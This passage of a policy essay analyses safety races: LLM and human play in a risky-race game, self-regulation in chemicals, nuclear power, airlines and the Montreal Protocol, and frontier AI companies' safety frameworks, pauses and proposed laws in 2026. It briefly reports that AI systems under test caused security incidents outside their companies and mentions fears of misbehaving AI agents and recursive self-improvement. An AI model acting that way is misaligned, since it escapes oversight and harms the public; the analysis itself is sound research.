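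Nobody gave Claude Opus 5 or the Gemini models the same test, so these errors don't show that those models were equally confused. An unsafe move by one of the seven models could reflect a judgement about the race, a mistake about the score or a reaction to a word in the instructions, and the published results don't show which.

Changes that should not matter still affected choices. When the researchers gave Qwen a card with the correct figures for the current round, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap. They also presented the same game through eight stories, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different behaviour from a neutral description when P stood for safe, by as much as 34 percentage points, but none did when Q stood for safe. Tests of understanding went very badly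 in this version, with only 12.5 per cent of position updates correct.

Instructions about character had an even larger effect. In the models that received them, changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. This contrast is weak evidence about the models' own attitudes, because telling a model to play a daring executive is close to telling it what to do.

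*Humans Are More Diverse* also includes races with three, four and five players, which the human experiment did not have. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time in these races, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The race models predict more corner-cutting as racers are added, but these results are a poor test of that because the income from each round stayed the same while more players shared it. In an all-safe group, each player earned 0.33 points per round with three players, earned nothing with four, and lost 0.2 with five. Adding players therefore reduced the income from playing safe as well as making it less competitive. Each combination of model, group size and risk level also had only ten races.

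### Why risk moved groups more than racers

The human experiments disagree partly because they compared different risks. Milinski and colleagues compared a risk at which groups did better by giving up with one at which they did much better by paying. In the race, safe play becomes better for the players as a group at a risk of about 13 per cent, so 60 and 90 per cent are both above the threshold. The comparison between 10 and 60 per cent, which crosses the threshold, found somewhat safer play at the higher risk. If that difference is real, higher risk made people more cautious in both games, but the effect was much smaller in the race.

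Several features of the race could have weakened their response:

- **The prize.** A free rider in the shared game could save at most €20. A racer could gain 50 points from one unsafe move in a close race, nearly as much as two safe players earned from the entire game.
- **Who was at risk.** Every member of a group that missed its target could lose everything. Only winners and ties could lose anything in the race, so a player who expected to lose had no reason to care whether the maximum was 60 or 90 per cent.
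- **What caution achieved.** A group that reached €120 was completely safe, even if some members had paid little. In the race, a player could avoid all risk only by being safe in every round, and a rival could then take the prize with a single unsafe move.

Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that the clear target matters a lot. Their groups faced a shared loss and had no prize to compete for, but they always failed when they did not know the target. Milinski and colleagues' players made no pledges, so communication cannot explain why their groups responded to risk, and group size should have made their task harder. The samples and stakes also differed. Players in the shared game had at most €40 at stake, while people online played for a £2 prize.

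An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the race one feature at a time. The first change could be to give both players 50 points regardless of who finished ahead, and have each face their own setback risk. With a maximum setback risk of 60 per cent, a player who was always unsafe against a safe rival would expect 28.6 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Even a single unsafe round would lower the player's expected score. If people became much safer, the original combination of rivalry and immunity for losers was keeping them from playing safely. If they were still unsafe half the time, confusion, boredom or small stakes would be a better explanation.

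A second version could keep the prize for the winner but also expose the loser to a setback, which would show how much the loser's immunity matters. In a third, one player's setback could destroy both players' earnings. The models predict different effects for this version, because shared harm gives players a common reason for caution but also makes a safe player's caution less useful. A fourth could remove the danger if at least two thirds of the pair's choices were safe, which would give the players a target like the one in the shared game.

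Such an experiment would need roughly 720 to 1,440 people. Testing whether rivalry changes the effect of risk takes at least four groups, one for each combination of low or high risk and a contested prize or none. If players varied as much as Domingos and Han found, each group would need about 180 people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points. Because partners influence each other, each group might need up to twice as many.

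None of these experiments tested an external rule, but one would be easy to add. In the race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a guaranteed fine of 10 points for each unsafe round would still leave a last-minute dash for the prize worth 93 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. A fine of 50 would reduce the value of the dash to 53. If players ignored the small fine but obeyed the large one, the size of the penalty would matter as the models predict. If the small fine also made them safer, they might be responding to the rule itself and to how they expect it to affect their rivals' behaviour.

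## What other hazardous industries and treaties show

Experimenters can add a rule to a game and see what changes. Outside the laboratory, rules usually come after an accident and alongside other changes, so it is harder to tell what effect each one had. But chemical companies, nuclear operators, airlines and states have had far more at stake than the £2 in a laboratory game, and some have operated under their rules for decades.

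### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Companies therefore shared both the damage from a rival's carelessness and the benefit of a rival's spending to improve the industry's reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes free riding to companies sharing the damage in this way.

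The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but let companies set their own targets, so a company could meet the waste reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

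King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the emissions reports that American plants must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate.

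Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and dirtier than similar companies. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. After 1990, the rest of the industry began to improve faster, but members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more, by drawing outside attention to them. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. In the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

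The evidence that the code did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. Members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants with data up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. They predicted membership from factors that should not themselves affect a plant's pollution, because companies that choose to join may already differ from the others.

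King and Lenox hoped that outside verification would fix the programme, and from 2005 members had to get third-party certification. Two later studies compared changes in emissions or accidents at members' plants with those at other plants between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. Another possible reason for the results is that auditors can certify only that members meet a programme's requirements, and the original code required procedures, not lower emissions.

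*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, lists a 2013 study of accidents by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran among those that found improvement. If the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution, this may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm its neighbours.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later listed what successful programmes have in common: some outside power to discipline members, such as the threat of government regulation; a clear and impartial check on compliance; and a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care had the forum from the start and added the check in 2005, but it never had much of the outside power.

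### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators had a similar shared reputation. In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident recommended changes for both the regulator and the companies. The political scientist Joseph Rees grouped the commission's main themes as management involvement, shared standards of conduct, learning from experience and professionalism, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

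An accident at one nuclear plant could raise costs at all the others. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima*, a paper hosted by an anti-nuclear group, argues that every major nuclear accident has led to stricter safety requirements and higher costs. Rees named his history of the industry *Hostages of Each Other* after this dependence.

When one operator's accident harms the whole industry, each operator has a good reason to watch the others, but may still have a reason to do too little itself. Suppose there are 50 operators, and an accident costs the responsible operator $2 billion and each of the others $100 million in new requirements. A $30 million precaution would lower one operator's chance of an accident by one percentage point. This would save that operator $20 million on average, so it would not pay for the precaution. The other 49 would save another $49 million between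 them, so the 50 operators together would be better off if it did.

Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect their plants and press the weaker ones to improve. Rees calls the resulting change in safety a surprising success for self-regulation. But the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also oversaw the plants and could shut them down. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

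Inspectors from within the industry know how a well-run plant works, and operators may be more open with them than with a regulator, but the regulator could impose a penalty that no operator could refuse. Rees called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Two referrals might mean that the threat was usually enough or that INPO was reluctant to report its own members, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

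It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. All American nuclear operators belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were in the chemical industry. The government also tightened its supervision at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulation and enforcement after the accident, followed by an attack on both in Congress in the 1990s.

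King and Lenox point to two other differences between the nuclear industry and Responsible Care. Fewer nuclear companies had to cooperate, and government regulation reduced competition between them. A utility that neglected maintenance might save money, but it could seldom use the savings to take over a rival's market. Any of these differences could explain why nuclear operators did better than chemical companies. King and Lenox treat the need for sanctions from informed outsiders as a hypothesis, and two industries are too few to test it.

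### Airlines: more competition under the same safety rules

Experiments with the two-player race never varied the amount of competition, but the deregulation of American airlines came closer to doing so. In 1978, Congress gave airlines much more freedom to enter markets and set fares while leaving safety regulation in place.

Airline accidents did not become more common after deregulation in 1978, though critics had expected airlines to spend less on maintenance. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the economist Nancy Rose extended the 1955–1977 accident trend to 1986 and found that accident rates after deregulation were close to it or slightly below it. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety*, which also favours deregulation, finds that safety improved at about the same pace before and after 1978. Its reasons include the survival of safety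 regulation as well as market incentives.

A trend cannot show what would have happened without deregulation. Better aircraft and navigation could have hidden a small loss of safety caused by competition. The result also does not show how competing airlines would behave without safety rules, because those rules stayed in force.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were smaller. Bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, but the pattern also fits models in which companies short of money spend less on safety. Rose suggests the finding may matter for where regulators send their inspectors.

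Both findings can be true. If competition reduces some airlines' profits and increases others', average safety may hardly change while the weakest airlines become more dangerous. Inspectors who concentrate on those airlines could also prevent some of the harm. The equivalent in a technology race would be to watch the teams that are running out of money as closely as the leaders, although the laboratory evidence that falling behind makes people reckless was weak.

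Airlines have other reasons to be careful. A crash destroys an expensive aircraft, and passengers who hear about it can book with someone else. Airlines also learn from each other's accidents, because the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates crashes and publishes the causes. The lessons are a public good that no airline has to pay for alone. Market pressure, published investigations and safety rules all operated both before and after 1978, so we cannot tell from the accident trend how much each contributed.

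### The Montreal Protocol: a threat among equals

No regulator has authority over states as the NRC has over nuclear operators. This was a problem when scientists linked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the loss of the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Any country that gave up CFCs would pay the full cost of doing so but share the benefit with the world. Its factories could also lose business to countries that still allowed CFCs, and the extra production there would offset part of its cut.

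In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to reduce production and consumption of CFCs. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, every member of the United Nations later ratified it, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of the CFC treaty's success to its ban on members trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined, the market left to the others shrank until they had little choice but to join too. Barrett writes that members never had to carry out the threatened ban. Other countries believed the threat because imposing the ban would have benefited members by stopping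 CFC production from moving abroad.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model a broader version of this idea, in which members put tariffs on all goods from non-members. Using their payoffs for eleven countries, a country saves 3 by leaving the environmental work to others and loses 1 for each country with which it has a trade war. Members and non-members each trade freely within their own group and put tariffs on the other. If k of the other ten countries have joined, a newcomer gains free trade with those k and loses it with the remaining 10 − k, for a net trade gain of 2k − 10.

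| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade gain from joining | −10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Total gain from joining | −13 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 7 |

Without the tariffs, a country's payoff would always be 3 higher if it stayed out, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With them, a country does better by joining once seven others have, which makes this a coordination game. But the threat has to be large enough. If each trade war lowered a country's payoff by only 0.2, joining would never be the better choice, even for the last country left outside.

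Staying out is still risk-dominant. If a country considers every number of other members from zero to ten equally likely, the trade gains and losses cancel, and staying out is better by the original 3. This holds however much a trade war costs, as long as non-members can retaliate. States that linked trade to the environment one by one could therefore end up with trade wars and no environmental protection.

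Requiring a minimum number of members removes most of this danger. If the treaty takes effect only after eight countries sign, the first signatories risk nothing by signing early. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol this way, and cite a 2015 study by Wagner in which adoption by some countries led others to adopt. In their own experiment, players tried to link the two issues more often when any one of them could start the link, but they coordinated better when enough of them had to vote for it first. Groups did better overall with the vote.

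The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a penalty but no comparable threat. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett objects that the country had to inflict this punishment on itself. The country also had to agree to its limit for the next period, so it could insist on one loose enough to cancel the penalty. In 2005, Canada's emissions were 30 per cent above its target.

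Montreal also did better for reasons other than the trade ban. The damage from ozone loss was large, substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and CFC makers were in the best position to sell them. Rich countries had also paid $2.27 billion by July 2007 to help poorer ones comply. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that some influential states would have gained by acting alone. Those states were not in a prisoner's dilemma, so the trade ban probably mattered most for countries that were less keen to act.

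The states in the Montreal Protocol organised the CFC phase-out themselves, and they were the ones threatening the trade ban. For companies that made CFCs, the phase-out was an external rule enforced by their governments. The treaty therefore supports the claim that equals can discipline one another, but not the claim that companies could have done the same without governments.

### Where a winner-take-all race differs

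A trade ban works only if a country would lose more from being excluded than it could gain by staying out. In the example with eleven countries, joining brings a country at most 10 in trade. A country that expected to win a prize worth 12 by staying out would do so even if all the others had joined. Neither CFC production nor electricity generation offered a prize of that kind. Airlines' competition for routes and passengers was closer to a race, but a second airline on a route could still sell tickets.

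People also had time to respond to all four problems. The chemical industry started Responsible Care five years after Bhopal, and the nuclear industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island. Both industries survived their accidents and could change their practices afterwards. If nobody could recover from the first serious accident in a race, it would be too late to found an institution in response.

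People could also see much of the damage. Crashes are hard to hide, and scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from space. King and Lenox could compare chemical plants only because American law required the plants to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. When a software company skips a test, there is no physical sign for outsiders to notice.

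The four cases are not a random sample either. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in several industries, found that trade associations imposed these codes only where the public thought companies lacked self-control, could not be trusted or did dangerous work. Industries that stayed safe without a code would not appear in such a study. The nuclear and ozone cases are well known largely because people regard them as successes, so they are weak evidence of how often this kind of cooperation works.

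Failed promises attract less attention. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, and Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg then each pledged to make it. Barrett reports that none of them did, and that global emissions had risen by 32 per cent by 2004.

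## What frontier AI companies have done without and with rules

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have written their own safety codes, much as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Some have also voluntarily paused work and asked governments to restrain the whole industry.

The models suggest what behavior to look for in companies. If companies imitate whatever succeeds, a successful shortcut should spread, and experimental participants did tend to copy a rival's unsafe move. In a stag hunt, companies should offer to be safe if the others are. A company should hold back even alone if an accident would harm it enough, especially if its lead is large enough to absorb the delay. A company in a prisoner's dilemma should ask for a rule that binds every company and avoid one that binds only itself.

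### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's voluntary plan for handling severe risks from its models. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

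The check on overall risk could rule out almost any adjustment or almost none, depending on how much risk OpenAI itself judges its system would add. Suppose a rival releases a system without a certain safeguard, creating a 10 per cent chance that attackers cause a disaster within a year. If attackers would gain nothing from a second such system, OpenAI could drop the same safeguard without adding to the danger. If the second system created its own independent 10 per cent chance, the total would rise to 19 per cent.

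Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats the safety of frontier models as a global public good. It argues that some of the company's precautions will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The February 2025 version also said that the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind had removed that clause by September 2025, and it is also absent from version 3.1, which Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates to April 2026.

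Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem when it published the February 2025 version. To see why, suppose five companies each have a 20 per cent chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves in a given year, and better security would cut a company's chance to 2 per cent. One theft is enough to put everyone at risk. The table shows how much each additional company with better security lowers the chance of at least one theft.

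| Other companies with better security | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of a theft, in percentage points | 7 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

If a theft anywhere cost each company 100 and better security cost 12, the investment would be worthwhile for a company only after three others had made it. In this coordination game, a company might reasonably make its precautions depend on its rivals'. But the first company to improve its security still reduces the risk by 7 points, so the claim that precautions work only if everyone takes them is too strong.

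Anthropic originally made a promise that did not depend on what its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

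In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up a demanding promise before any rival had forced it to choose between breaking that promise and falling behind.

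The same policy lists what Anthropic plans to do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard on its own. The two lists differ more for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. For these, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses, but recommends that the industry go further and make misuse or theft unlikely even by well-funded teams. The difference roughly shows how much safety a company will not promise on its own, although some of it may reflect unsolved technical problems.

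A common rule could also make some precautions less burdensome. Anthropic notes that companies under a credible industry-wide regime would not have to protect their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from one another.

Anthropic has also made commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations. A player in a stag hunt would behave this way, but the condition is hard to meet. If four rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all four would comply is only 41 per cent. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier conditional pledge to slow down, because at least one rival would always refuse.

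### Slowing down alone

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI unilaterally paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, it did this even though it put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. In the preceding months, AI systems being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents outside the companies.

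Anthropic has held back models too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months (reported by Tech Trenches). On 30 November he announced that the company would wait at least six weeks before training its next model. He might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

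With these decisions, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone, at least for a short time. This contradicts the strongest version of the argument that no company can do so. Semafor had reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested slowing down was impossible without help from regulators.

The size of a company's lead may explain how long it can delay without losing first place. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team takes as much care as it can without letting its rival overtake. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead, but it could put the company in second place if its closest rival were only a month behind. A leader's short pause is therefore weak evidence that it would stay cautious in a close race.

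Anthropic's delay affected a training run that had not yet produced anything to sell. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to offset some of the lost time. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and planned to move more than 100 others. It also kept selling new models. Tech Trenches lists one release on 22 September and two more on 9 November.

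According to a New York Times article quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if it could not guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei rejected the idea and said that the company could pace itself "without shooting itself in the foot". The race models predict similar behavior from a leader that is cautious only as long as it can keep its lead.

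Outsiders can't easily check a pause of this kind. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. But the company had already told prospective shareholders in October that it had delayed the training of a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so securities law, though written to protect investors, made this voluntary safety measure slightly easier to trust.

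### Asking to be bound together

Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives the example of job candidates who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The evolutionary models include the same kind of imitation, but here safety brings a quick reward because it attracts talented staff.

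The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters for recruitment. Amodei also acknowledges a drawback: the method works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

By September, Amodei thought copying good practices was not enough. Employees had called for joint restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and he linked to it in an essay on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of misbehaving AI agents could do catastrophic damage.

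His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have the same kind of access as employees and can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its rivals did. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors who agree to release products more slowly look a lot like a cartel, even if their purpose is to prevent accidents.

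Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as replying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, later praised a voluntary agreement on controls and audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Controls and audits can make development safer without slowing it, so his praise does not endorse a slower pace.

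Outside evaluation is the closest thing so far to a test of the race to the top. Seventeen days after Anthropic's promise, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The idea spread fast, but the companies made this commitment at the White House, amid growing public concern, so Anthropic's example may not have been the reason. An auditor who visits occasionally would also learn less than one with an employee's access.

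On 30 November, Amodei asked for a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of models with unacceptable risks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. He argued that a single company that did not comply could endanger the public. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, quotes his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

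Anthropic has begun a similar waiting period on its own, but for only 14 days. Such a wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can go on using the older model. If the new model made research 20 per cent faster, waiting 14 days would set the company back by about two days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would set it back by 10 to 15. Anthropic describes its own wait as an experiment, and the two rules may not cover the same models. Still, Anthropic accepts a short wait alone and wants one at least four times as long for everybody, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

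OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later. It had called for mandatory national safety rules in September. In its November essay, it asked for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a competitive disadvantage. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each new level of capability, and there would be limits on how far AI could surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay gives governments no specific role and names no verifier or penalty.

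OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. A common measure could help for the same reason that a known target helped Barrett and Dannenberg's groups. However, two models' perplexities are comparable only if both are tested on the same text in the same way. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged this difficulty, and that perplexity also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

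OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on this measure, although the figures are useful to competitors. As in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing them could calm the race if the companies are far apart but intensify it if they are almost level.

### The case against outside limits

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argued, as quoted by Ya Libnan, that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half at a start-up with $100 million.

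Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. That would remove most of the burden on small custom models, but it would not help a start-up trying to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor large companies have most reason to fear. The exemption would also leave some dangers in place. According to the same article, safety advocates have long warned that people can download smaller models and customise them with few safeguards.

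Some people who don't oppose regulation also distrust the companies' motives. The MisAnthropic Statement, quoted by Hashim and colleagues and signed by people who disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is, accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety promises while lobbying for self-serving rules. However, a rule that serves a company's interests can still be good. Selfish companies should want a rule that ends a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also support one that merely keeps out competitors, and it can be hard to tell from their lobbying alone which kind they are backing.

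The US administration prefers to rely on AI companies to police themselves. The vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump called the approach "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*). In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms offered to the companies: press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

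Foreign competition is the strongest reason for this position. If American law slowed American companies while Chinese companies kept going, the American companies would be like the four teams in the commitment model that bind themselves and let the fifth win the prize. Amodei shares part of this concern, and opposes stopping AI development because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

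American companies may keep their lead despite a modest delay, though. If a waiting period delayed each new model by 10 to 15 days, and they produced four a year, they would lose 40 to 60 days a year. A six-month lead over an unrestrained rival would then last about 3 to 4.5 years, if nothing else changed. Whether that is long enough depends on how long the safety work takes.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years are needed, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. If China insisted on racing, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing. He sees foreign competition as a reason to extend the rule to more countries, whereas the administration treats it as a reason to have no binding rule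 at home.

### Laws and an accord without penalties

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members is to oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

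The accord is not an external rule, because no authority can punish a company for breaking it. The president's signature only makes it more visible. The accord could help in a stag hunt by building trust, but it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma. Like Responsible Care, it began without penalties, but according to The Western Journal, the text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into laws later.

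The companies do face some binding law. The European Union has had powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, and California has a law on the transparency of frontier AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. It applies to models above certain legal thresholds of computing power, while the company keeps its older Preparedness Framework for its own, sometimes stricter, approach. The laws have clearly changed what OpenAI writes down, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't show whether they have changed how the company trains its models.

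Companies have also influenced the laws. GovAI reports that company frameworks served as a basis for the California law, the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Counting every practice that matches a law as a success for that law would therefore be misleading, because some companies had already adopted such practices voluntarily, and lawmakers may have chosen them for that reason.

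A law requiring companies to follow their own frameworks would also leave a gap if a company could rewrite its framework whenever a rival became careless. If a law had required Anthropic to keep its original promise to pause, but had let it change the promise after giving notice, Anthropic could still have dropped the promise in February. The law would usefully have made it harder to break the promise secretly, but it would not have removed the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

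Stronger proposals appeared in November. A report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI without human help, and to order emergency shutdowns. Hashim and colleagues report that the governor-elect promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January. Members of Congress announced a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum national requirements, and a new SAFE AI Act. Ya Libnan reports that there were still no new laws by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

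The power to stop a model's training or release would come much closer than an audit to what the race models require, because it could take the prize away from a careless company. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work more like the speed limits studied by Koh and Sanguanmoo, and an agency could extend it if the evidence was worrying. Both measures depend on inspectors who can tell when a company has trained or used an unannounced model.

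### Why companies might have paused

OpenAI and Anthropic may have paused because they feared harm to the public, but other motives would produce the same decision. Some of the work they did also protects the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, wanted better protection for its model weights before it trained the next model. Those weights are among its most valuable assets, so it has a reason to protect them from theft even if it ignores harm to outsiders.

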